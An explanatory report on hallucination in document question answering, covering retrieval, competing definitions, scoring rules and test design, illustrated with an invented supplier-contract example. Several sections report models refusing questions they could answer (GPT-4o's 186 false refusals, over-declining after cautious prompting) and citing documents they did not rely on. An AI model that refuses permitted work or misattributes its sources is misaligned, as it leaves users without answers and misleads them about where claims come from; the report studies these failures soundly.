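# Hallucination in document question answering: what counts, how a rate is measured, and what it can cost a business

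## How a language model answers questions from documents

In document question answering, a large language model answers questions from a particular set of documents, such as a company's contracts, policies, manuals or reports. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. The model receives the question together with text from the documents, and its answer should contain only what that text supports. A statement that the text contradicts or does not support is a hallucination.

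Companies supply the documents because the model's training didn't cover them. What a model learns in training is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these don't contain a client's files or yesterday's news. A company could train the model further on its own files, but that requires access to the parameters, which many vendors withhold, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. Supplying the text with the question avoids both problems. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) lists three ways to do this: put whole documents in front of the model, have a search pick out passages, or let the model run the searches itself. The second is the most common and is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a term that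 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020.

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how to end the contract with a supplier. Three of the company's thousands of files are relevant. The master agreement requires 90 days' written notice by registered post. An amendment from 2025 cuts the notice period to 60 days and changes nothing else. A price list gives the supplier's monthly charges.

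### From files to passages

Before anyone asks a question, software converts each file to plain text, a step developers call parsing. This is difficult because a PDF records where the characters sit on the page but often little about which heading a paragraph belongs under. *ChunkNorris* (2026), which presents a parsing tool, lists irregular formatting and the reconstruction of a document's logical flow among the main difficulties. Scans are harder still because they are images, with no searchable text until character-recognition software extracts it. If the 2025 amendment exists only as a scan that hasn't been through this software, a text search won't find the 60-day period.

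The software then splits the text into passages, or "chunks". According to OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the company's system by default makes passages of 800 tokens, each sharing 400 tokens with the next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 800 tokens are roughly 600 English words. A contract of 10,000 tokens yields 24 passages, and almost every sentence appears in two of them.

Passages overlap so that a clause cut off in one can appear whole in the next. Splitting text into windows of fixed length is fast and predictable, but as Tang and colleagues note, it cuts text in mid-thought. Suppose a cut falls between "90 days' notice in writing" and "by registered post". One passage then has the notice requirement without its strictest condition, and only the overlapping passage has the whole clause. Longer passages would make such cuts rarer but would bury the clause among unrelated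 ones. Some systems use a language model to choose the cutting points by content, which requires an extra pass over every document.

*Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of Indian government regulations, separately measures how much of the needed evidence survives parsing and splitting and how much of it the search finds. No search can return evidence that was lost in those earlier steps.

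### Finding the right passages

When the employee asks a question, a search ranks the passages by how well they match it, a step called retrieval. The older method compares words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage higher if it contains words from the question, and rare words count for more than common ones. This works well for a clause number or a product code, but badly for paraphrase. For example, a question about how to "get out of the deal" shares no useful word with a clause on "termination of this agreement".

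Vector search addresses this. A separate model turns every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the system compares the two lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's list, p is the passage's, and a higher value means a closer match in meaning. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on keyword similarity and 65% on similarity of meaning, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% and 28%. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings, since neither is reliably better. Tang and colleagues cite a study of retrieval for language modelling in which plain BM25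 beat three popular vector methods.

Two refinements are common. The system may rewrite the question before searching. In OpenAI's example, a polite request to know the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". After the first search, a second model, the re-ranker, may score the candidate passages again. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains that this helps because embedding similarity is only a rough guide to relevance, whereas a re-ranker processes the question and the passage together. Re-ranking takes longer, so the system uses it only on the short list.

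OpenAI's search returns at most ten passages unless the developer asks for more. The developer can also set a minimum score, which excludes irrelevant passages and sometimes useful ones too. The passages the model receives are called the retrieved context. In the invented example, these are the termination clause of the master agreement, the amendment, and the price list, which mentions the supplier throughout but contains nothing about notice.

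The ranking measures how closely each passage resembles the question. An amendment gets no higher score for overriding the agreement it amends, so a slightly different question might have retrieved only the old 90-day clause.

### Whole documents, and agents that search

The search may be unnecessary for a single contract. A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while producing an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, one million tokens is about 2,500 pages, which is ample room for an agreement, an amendment and a price list but far too little for a large company's archive.

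Giving the model whole documents removes the risk that a search will miss the amendment. But it also gives the model a lot of irrelevant text, and Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text gets longer. Some products use both methods. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, the Claude assistant loads all of a project's files while they fit, then switches to searching them as they approach the limit, and shows an indicator on the screen when it does. So after a colleague uploads more files, Claude may answer a question by searching a contract that it previously loaded in full.

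In an agent, the language model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, whereas in an ordinary pipeline the developer fixes the steps in advance and the model only writes the answer at the end. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Microsoft. Its model can search the company's files with up to five versions of a query at once, look for particular words inside one document, or open a document and read up to 1,800 lines of it. After each result, it either takes another step or answers with citations. With the supplier contract, such an agent might open the master agreement, find the 90-day clause, and then search for later amendments, which a system limited to a single search cannot do. In a tutorial for its Azure search service, Microsoft now recommends the agentic approach, but calls the classic one simpler and still a good choice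 where it meets the need.

The system that Suresh and colleagues built allows 15 rounds by default, after which the model must answer with whatever it has found. When the accumulated text reaches 128,000 tokens, the model summarizes its reasoning and names the sources to keep, and the system deletes the other search results. An agent's retrieved context is therefore the text that remains when it writes its answer. This may be much less than the agent opened, which matters to anyone checking the answer later.

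### Writing the answer

All of these methods end with a prompt, the complete text that the model receives. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt that Bloomberg used in a month-long pilot of an internal assistant with 55 employees. Bloomberg instructed the model to answer only "based on the text from the documents provided", to put a numbered reference at the end of each relevant sentence, and to reply "Not sufficient information to answer" to questions that the documents did not answer. The retrieved documents come after these instructions, followed by the employee's question.

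The model now produces the answer one token at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the successive tokens and the bar means "given". The passages affect every factor, because they are part of the prompt. So do the model's parameters, because they do the calculating, and the parameters carry what the model learned in training. Nothing in the procedure restricts the answer to what the passages contain. The instruction to use only the documents is itself more text in the prompt. It makes outside material less likely to appear, and that is all it can do.

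*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which is stored in a model's parameters, from contextual knowledge, which is supplied in its prompt. Models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and Augenstein concludes that how and when they do so is still poorly understood. Earlier research reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly indicates that a model asked whether a statement follows from a given premise may judge by whether the statement appeared in its training text.

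It is easy to see how this could play out with the supplier contract. A model's training text is likely to include a great many contracts and pages of advice on ending them. Plenty of those mention an exit fee, and plenty allow notice by email. After two sentences about notice periods, a sentence about an exit fee is a perfectly ordinary continuation, whatever this particular contract provides. Nor does a gap in the passages reliably stop the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual methods of training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so that models produce plausible statements where they should admit to not knowing. (Which of these things happened in a given answer is a separate question, and takes some detective work.)

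Many assistants add citations, and the method they use matters. In the Bloomberg pilot, the model wrote the links as part of its answer, so it generated them by the same process as every other word. Kabra and colleagues use "citation drift" to mean a link to a real document that does not contain the text in question. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a stricter method, in which software splits the documents into sentences, the model marks which of them a claim relies on, and the software copies their exact words for the reader. The reader doesn't have to search a long file, but must still judge whether the quoted sentence supports the claim. Some claims may also have no citation. For example, when a developer asks for a list of extracted values, Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for each one. The feature also cannot cite a scan without extractable text.

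### The five claims in the invented answer

Suppose the assistant tells the employee: "You can end the contract with 60 days' notice, given in writing. This notice period dates from a 2025 change. An exit fee of two months' charges applies. You may send the notice by email." The reply reads well, and every sentence sounds like something a contract would provide. Checking it means breaking it into claims, which are the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and then comparing each claim with the retrieved context.

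| Claim | What the three passages contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 60 days | The amendment cuts 90 days to 60 | Supported |
| Notice must be in writing | The master agreement requires it | Supported |
| The change dates from 2025 | The amendment bears that date | Supported |
| An exit fee of two months' charges applies | Monthly charges, but nothing about an exit fee | Unsupported |
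| Notice by email is accepted | The master agreement requires registered post | Contradicted |

A supported claim follows from the retrieved context, sometimes only from two passages read together, as with the 60 days. The exit fee is an unsupported claim because the passages do not state it, imply it or rule it out. The claim about email is a contradicted claim because it conflicts with a passage. Both count as hallucinations in this report, although not all researchers define the term the same way.

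The comparison tests the answer's faithfulness, meaning its agreement with the retrieved context. Correctness is agreement with the facts, and an answer can have either property without the other. Suppose a clause on page 30 of the master agreement, which the search did not return, does impose a fee of two months' charges. The claim would then be correct but unsupported. If the search had instead missed the amendment and the assistant had answered "90 days", the answer would have been faithful to the only passage available but wrong. Microsoft similarly warns users of its Copilot assistant, in *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, that an earlier version of a file can produce an outdated answer.

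A person or a judge model can make the comparison. A judge model is a language model used to decide whether the context supports a claim. The results over many answers give two measures. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinations, and the supplier answer adds two hallucinations and five claims to that count. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucination. The supplier answer counts as one bad answer in that rate, as it would if all five of its claims were hallucinations.

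Some questions have no answer in the passages. If the employee had asked for the limit on the supplier's liability, none of the three passages would have helped, and the assistant should have said so. Such a question counts as unanswerable even if the figure is in another file. Bloomberg's prompt provides a set reply for these cases, whereas Microsoft says Copilot may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source. An assistant that names a specific sum instead has fabricated it, and the fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that get a fabricated answer.

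## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

The two bad marks against the supplier answer came from a strict rule, under which a checker compares each claim with the retrieved context and with nothing else. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, put this rule into formal terms. Let C be the retrieved context, and split the answer A into claims c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Every claim gets one of three labels:

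label(cᵢ, C) ∈ {supported, unsupported, contradicted}

The answer A contains a hallucination if

label(cᵢ, C) ≠ supported, for at least one claim cᵢ

Yu and colleagues themselves call the labels "entailed", "baseless" and "contradicted". Claims are checked only against C, so a claim that every expert would accept still fails if nothing in C supports it.

The standard is this strict so that anyone can check a verdict by reading the retrieved documents. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Such details vary between plans and change over time, so what the model learned in training is poor evidence about this particular plan.

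The result depends a good deal on how the answer is split into claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, without an unexplained "it" or "this", and has to keep its qualifiers. Cutting "You may leave early if the supplier agrees" to "You may leave early", for example, removes the condition. Yu and colleagues also withhold the documents from the model that splits the answer, so that the claims reflect the answer as written and not a version corrected to match the documents.

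This rule is hard to apply to the supplier contract because two of its passages are inconsistent. The master agreement gives 90 days and the amendment gives 60, so the answer "60 days" follows from the amendment but conflicts with the master agreement. Somebody has to decide that the amendment prevails, because the formula doesn't specify which passage takes precedence.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that every definition of hallucination depends on choices that usually go unstated. An evaluator has to choose a reference source that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for resolving conflicts. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because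 it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

Liu and colleagues are more lenient than Yu and colleagues on one point. They sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. In another of their examples, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital. If a model names a capital, that claim is a hallucination, but its claim that two million people live there is unknown. The invented exit fee in the supplier answer would also be unknown, so a company that wants to catch invented fees needs the stricter rule.

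### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it had a positive meaning. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it described software that filled in plausible detail in an image. Researchers in machine translation then used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text.

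The division into two kinds goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Annotators compared one-sentence summaries with the 500 BBC articles they summarized. A summary contained a hallucination if any part of it was unsupported by the article, though paraphrases and inferences were allowed. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresented material from the article, while extrinsic ones added material that it didn't contain. For example, a summary of an article about the London mayoral race called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This was intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't confirm that he had held it. A summary that renamed the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel" was extrinsic.

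Two years later, Ji and colleagues gave the terms what is now their standard wording. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can't be verified from it. This differs slightly from the distinction Maynez and colleagues drew. They might well have called the exit fee of two months' charges intrinsic, because it is based on the monthly charges in the price list. Under Ji and colleagues' definition it is extrinsic, because no passage confirms it or rules it out.

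*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined both terms again, to cover the large amount of text that language models now write without any source. It uses "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for content that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Under these definitions, the exit fee and the claim about email are both intrinsic. A published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure additions to a document or departures from the training data, and the reader has to look up which. "Unsupported" and "contradicted" are safer terms because they directly describe how a claim relates to the context.

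The field still has not settled on a definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, which is close to the definition Kim and colleagues want everyone to adopt.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

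Faithfulness and correctness can combine in four ways. The table assumes that page 30 of the master agreement really does impose the exit fee.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "60 days", with the amendment in the context | "90 days", with only the old master agreement in the context |
| **Not faithful** | "An exit fee of two months' charges applies", with page 30 missing from the context | "You may send notice by email", with the registered-post clause in the context |

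A hallucination rate counts the two unfaithful answers, but the two incorrect answers are the ones that hurt a business. Only the email claim is both unfaithful and incorrect, so the rate misses the other incorrect answer. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't guarantee correct answers.

The outdated "90 days" is the more worrying of these. The model answered from the text it was given, as instructed, and the fault lies with the search or with whoever filed the amendment. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe a real example in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of AI tools for legal research. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard as current law and linked to a genuine decision that no court had overturned. But the part it relied on described an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so the answer matched its source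 but was wrong in law. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case with roughly the right words, which is why Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case.

If the amendment had been in the context and the model had still answered "90 days", the answer would have been a contradicted claim. Whether the same answer counts as a hallucination therefore depends on what the search returned. An evaluator who saves the answers but not the retrieved passages can't tell these cases apart later.

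The exit fee is the opposite case, a true statement that no passage given to the model supports. Page 30 was not in the model's input, so the answer was a guess that happened to be correct. The same guess would be wrong for a supplier whose contract has no exit fee.

A true claim can even contradict the context. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries labelled by human annotators, describes a hypothetical passage which states that water has a smell. A model that calls water odorless has hallucinated, even though the claim is true. This matters for documents such as price lists. If a list contains a misprint, the company wants the assistant to report the printed price, perhaps with a warning, rather than silently replace it with a likelier one.

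Magesh and colleagues measured the legal tools they tested against the law as it stands, because lawyers need to know the law. They add in a footnote that for contract analysis, comparing the output with the text given to the tool would be more important.

### How different studies score the same answer

A shorter reply to the employee might say, without citations, "You need to give 60 days' written notice, and an exit fee of two months' charges applies." The fee is real, but the search missed page 30, where the clause appears. Under the strict rule, the fee makes this reply a hallucination. It would be classified differently under the definitions used in other studies.

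Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. It instructs each model to use only the given passage and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The exit fee breaks these instructions. The ban on inference also goes further than the strict rule, because it excludes "The notice period is 30 days shorter than it used to be", which takes only a subtraction and which both Maynez and colleagues and Yu and colleagues would accept. However, only the model that writes the summary receives these instructions. A separate detection model then gives the whole summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so whether a harmless subtraction is counted depends on the detector.

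Bao and colleagues use three categories for the summaries in their collection:

- A *questionable* case is one on which reasonable people may disagree. "Two months' notice" for 60 days might be an example.
- A *benign* hallucination is clearly absent from the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. "Registered post gives you proof of delivery" would qualify.
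- An *unwanted* hallucination is any other clear one. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor factual.

The exit fee is hard to classify. An annotator who knows about page 30 might call it benign. One who has only the three passages would have no reason to think it factual, since world knowledge doesn't cover one company's contract with one supplier, and would probably call it unwanted.

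These choices change the results substantially. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries contained one. Adding the questionable cases raised the figure to 52%, and adding the benign ones raised it to 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49% to 84%, and it fell from fourth place among ten models to seventh. All these rates are high because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The extra categories also made the labels less reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators was 0.75 on the clear cases but 0.58 once questionable cases had their own category.

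Magesh and colleagues first ask whether a response is correct, and they count any factual error as a hallucination. If the response is correct, they ask whether it is grounded, meaning that its key statements cite legal sources that really support them. The supplier reply is correct, since the fee exists, but it cites nothing, so they would class it as "ungrounded", which is incomplete but not a hallucination. If the assistant adds a citation to the price list, the reply becomes "misgrounded" and counts as a hallucination, because it falsely claims that the price list supports it. They draw this distinction because a false citation misleads the reader, while a missing one leaves the reader without help. They also use "grounded" as a lawyer would, whereas a computer scientist would call an answer grounded if it followed the documents supplied, even outdated ones.

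Roig scores answers against a key written before the documents existed, and reports a kind of accuracy under the name "faithfulness". The figure covers questions about single documents and questions about things the documents don't contain. Any wrong answer lowers it if the model had enough information to answer correctly. If the question was about the notice period, the supplier reply would probably pass despite the exit fee, because 60 days matches the key. Wrong totals across several documents go into a separate score, because they may come from bad arithmetic or an incomplete search of the text. Miscounting the contracts due to expire this year, for example, would not lower the faithfulness figure.

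Finally, *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test built from Korean financial documents, sorts hallucinations into five types and would class the exit fee as "unverifiable". The other types include some failures that contain no false statement. The table adds two more responses to show the differences.

| Rule | Adds a real exit fee found in no passage, without a citation | Answers "90 days" from the outdated agreement alone | Replies "I can't answer that", with the amendment in the context |
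|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Hallucination | Faithful | No claim to check |
| Vectara (for summaries) | Hallucination, if the detector catches it | Faithful | Left out of the rate |
| Bao and colleagues (for summaries) | Benign or unwanted, depending on what the annotator knows | Faithful | No category |
| Magesh and colleagues | Incomplete | Hallucination | Incomplete |
| Roig | Passes, if the question was about notice | Not scored, since the information was insufficient | Lowers the score |
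| Cho and colleagues | Hallucination | Faithful | Hallucination |

Only Magesh and colleagues' rule counts the outdated answer as a hallucination. To apply it, a checker must know the right answer independently of what the search returned. For a company's own documents, someone has to read the whole file to find that answer.

### When the assistant declines to answer

Cho and colleagues first ask whether the context contains enough evidence to answer the question. If it does, a response can go wrong in four ways: it can contradict the context, add something unverifiable, fail to address what was asked, or refuse to answer (a "false refusal"). If the evidence is missing, answering anyway is a "false acceptance".

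Kim and colleagues take the opposite view of refusals. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so "I don't know" never counts, even when the model could have answered correctly. They argue that readers who see an admission of uncertainty can tell that something may be wrong, whereas a confident error gives them no cue to check. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed that confident errors and admissions of uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said that their own papers had done so.

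This disagreement can reverse a comparison between models. Cho and colleagues gave the same 404 questions to two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a judge model to classify the responses. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All five types | 214 (53.0%) | 68 (16.8%) |
| All types except false refusals | 28 (6.9%) | 65 (16.1%) |
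| Only contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant answers | 14 (3.5%) | 21 (5.2%) |

GPT-4o looks three times as bad as Gemini on the first line but better on the other two. GPT-4o refused 186 questions that it could have answered, while Gemini refused only three. But Gemini answered 44 questions that it should have declined. Someone choosing between these models would learn very little from a single "hallucination rate".

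The definition doesn't always make this much difference. Cho and colleagues also examined 224 confirmed hallucinations from a financial chatbot in use. Of these, 73 were fabricated details, 65 were false acceptances, and only 11 were false refusals, so leaving out the refusals would hardly change the total.

Kim and colleagues have the better case for document question answering, because a wrongful refusal wastes the employee's time but doesn't give anyone a false contract term. Refusals should still be reported, since otherwise an assistant that declined every question would have a perfect record. Vectara deals with this by publishing each model's answer rate, the share of articles it agreed to summarize, next to its hallucination rate. False acceptances need no special rule, because a specific answer to an unanswerable question is already an unsupported claim.

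Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on its wording. "I couldn't find a notice period" is a refusal, but "The contract has no notice period" is a claim about the contract, and the amendment in the context contradicts it. An employee who believed that claim might give no notice. Hedged statements are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true", and Kim and colleagues would class "I'm not sure, but there may be an exit fee" as uncertainty rather than hallucination. Under the strict rule, the passages support the hedged suggestion no better than the flat one. Evaluators need to settle such cases in writing before scoring starts, or each annotator will settle them differently.

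### What a citation adds

When an assistant cites a document after a sentence, it also asserts that the document supports the sentence. That assertion can be false even when the sentence itself is supported. If the assistant writes "60 days" and cites the price list, the amendment in the context supports the claim, but the citation is wrong. A claim-level rate doesn't count this error, so wrong citations need to be counted separately or treated as hallucinations, as Magesh and colleagues do.

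Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, go a step further and ask whether the model used the document it cites. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement, so that the model relied on it when writing.

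Most evaluations test the second condition. Some papers call that "faithfulness" too, so "support" and "reliance" are clearer names for the second and third conditions. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. It may have read the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for a document that matched. The output is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second route post-rationalization. A model that does this less carefully might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

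Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first predicted which documents were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with them. The researchers took short phrases that the model had attached citations to, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them into other documents, where they had no context and weren't evidence for anything. Then they ran the questions again. The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the reruns. It cited the document with the added phrase in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

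This is decent evidence that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence of how often that happens in normal use. Wallat and colleagues report in their summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from documents altered to attract a bad citation. The test also assumes that the extra phrase didn't change how the model arrived at its answer, which they acknowledge they couldn't verify without looking inside the model. It covers only one model, from 2024.

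Even when a citation is correct, it matters whether the model relied on the cited document, because documents change. Suppose the model answers "60 days" because that is a common notice period, and then finds the amendment to cite. If a new amendment cuts the period to 45 days next year, the model may still answer 60. Wallat and colleagues' definition suggests testing for reliance by changing the relevant fact in the document. If someone changes 60 to 45 in a test copy of the amendment and the model still answers 60, with no other passage to justify it, the model did not rely on the amendment it cited.

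However, the hallucination rate should not depend on whether the model relied on the context. A claim that the context supports should count as supported, regardless of how the model reached it.

### Whether true additions should count

The obvious objection to the strict rule is that it penalizes answers for being helpful. Maynez and colleagues, whose paper gave the field its terms, point out that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. They argued that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they are factual and improve it. Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summaries and higher in open-ended chat, where the user also wants to be engaged. Bao and colleagues created their benign category because users often value what a model adds.

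The case for the strict rule shouldn't rest on older evidence that additions tend to be wrong. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong, but they tested systems from 2017 to 2020, which were far weaker than today's. That percentage is probably a poor guide to current models.

A better reply is that an unsupported claim about a private document is hard to check. A reader can look up a football result in many places, but the exit fee in a private contract appears only in that contract. If the passages don't mention the fee, the employee must either trust the assistant or read the whole agreement, which the assistant was meant to make unnecessary. The rule still allows the correct answer, because if the fee really is on page 30, a better search will retrieve the clause, and the same sentence becomes a supported claim that anyone can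 verify in a few seconds.

The strict rule works well for facts about the company's own affairs but less well for general knowledge. "Registered post gives you proof of delivery" is true, useful and easy to confirm elsewhere, yet it gets the same label as an invented fee. A company could reasonably keep the label and add a second one for seriousness, much as Bao and colleagues do. It could also let the assistant offer general advice under a separate heading, and check that advice against other sources.

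Either way, someone has to decide which additions are harmless, and it is easy to get this wrong. "Suppliers generally accept notice by email" also sounds like general knowledge and may be true of most suppliers, but an employee who acted on it would breach the registered-post clause.

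## Choosing the questions and documents to test on

Even with written rules for scoring answers, the choice of questions and documents can more than double the hallucination rate measured for the same assistant.

### Real questions and written ones

If a company's assistant is already in use, the log of what employees have asked is a good source of test questions. But few logged questions may show how the assistant behaves when the answer is missing. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, started with 491 real questions, mostly from the logs of working systems in China, in fields such as energy, law and medicine. Only 12 of the resulting cases had passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer, so the researchers constructed another 215.

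Without a log, people have to write the questions, and what they can see while writing affects what they ask. Someone with the contract open will mostly ask about things it contains, often in its own words. For RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports, physicians wrote their questions from the patient's referral without seeing the report. As a result, 154 of the 614 test questions (25%) have no answer in the report, according to *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026). Similarly, a manager who deals with the supplier but hasn't read the contract lately will probably write more realistic questions than the lawyer who drafted it.

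Language models can write questions far more cheaply than people can, but someone has to check the questions. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) had one model write questions about the video game Minecraft from pages of its wiki, and a second model check them. The researchers then read every question labelled unanswerable and threw out 21 malformed ones, including some about items the game doesn't have, such as steel.

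### Live search or fixed passages

An evaluator can let the system search for passages as it normally would, or give every model the same passages. Live search tests the whole system. If the search misses the 2025 amendment and the assistant answers "90 days", only a live test can reveal the problem. Fixed passages test the model alone, so they are fairer for comparing two models.

Thakur and colleagues used live search to retrieve five passages per question. For 9% of their 700 answerable questions, the passage that supplied the answer was not among the five. Unless another retrieved passage contained the same fact, those questions were in effect unanswerable. Anyone who runs a live test therefore has to check what the search returned before deciding which questions the model could have answered.

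The search procedure also affected how often the 27 models gave an "I don't know" response. On 300 questions whose answers were not in the collection, they did so 17.1% of the time with no search, 56.4% with one search, and 46.4% when they could request up to two more. On answerable questions, the extra searches raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Thakur and colleagues can't isolate the cause of the drop in "I don't know" responses, but they describe a model that first responded that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

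The search method may also matter. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a system with vector search answered four of five unanswerable questions, while an agent answered none of them but also declined eight questions it could have answered. Five questions are far too few to rank search methods. A company can get the benefits of both test designs by running a live test, saving the retrieved passages, and giving those same passages to other models.

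Testers also choose how much text to give the model. When Thakur and colleagues retrieved ten passages instead of five, models became less likely to respond that the answer was missing. The safest choice is to test with the same amount of text the assistant will receive in use.

### Questions with no answer

Unanswerable questions vary widely in difficulty. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) tested an easy kind by supplying five irrelevant documents with each question. GPT-5-nano, a small model, detected that the answer was missing in 94% of cases, and two other models did so in more than 99%. Miao and colleagues supplied passages that were on the right topic but insufficient to answer the question. The best of their 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined only 42.7% of the questions, and the worst declined 6.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than GPT-5-nano, so the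 difference must come mostly from the questions and instructions. In the supplier example, a question about an exit fee is harder to decline when the passages include a list of monthly charges than when they include the canteen menu.

Some questions rest on a false premise, such as "When does our free trial with this supplier end?" when there is no trial. An assistant should not invent a date, but it should not reject a premise too quickly either. Thakur and colleagues gave models wiki pages from before April 2025 and asked about items that appeared on the wiki later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item was not recognized in the game and would provide 0 points, but the correct number is 4. The researchers call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct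 admission of ignorance. A company's assistant makes the same mistake if it says "We have no contract with that supplier" when the contract exists but nobody has uploaded it.

Other questions are partly answerable or too vague. "How much notice do we have to give?" is vague if the company has forty suppliers. SemEval-2026 Task 8, an academic competition, included both kinds, and *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entrant's report, found that the vague ones were the hardest for every model. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 out of 1 on answerable questions but 0.34 on vague ones. Models tend to pick one plausible reading of a vague question and answer that.

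A test should also use the prompt that the assistant will have in practice, because instructions affect how often a model declines to answer. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports on a medical exam, taken without documents, in which "I don't know or cannot answer" was the right choice for 162 questions. GPT-6 Sol, at a medium reasoning setting, made that choice for only 8.6% of them when it hadn't been told that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research on the same exam, a warning raised GPT-4o's figure from 3.7% to around 50%. But prompting a model to be careful can also make it decline too often. When Sinha and McDonald added a worked example of an unanswerable question to their prompt, 12 of 13 models declined more of the answerable ones, and three-quarters of the answers they withdrew had been largely right.

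### Keeping out what the model already knows

If a document was public before a model was trained, the model may be able to answer questions about it without using the passages provided. A correct answer is then weak evidence that the model can answer questions about a contract that was not in its training text. Internal contracts are unlikely to be in that text, but a supplier's published terms, a regulation or an annual report may well be.

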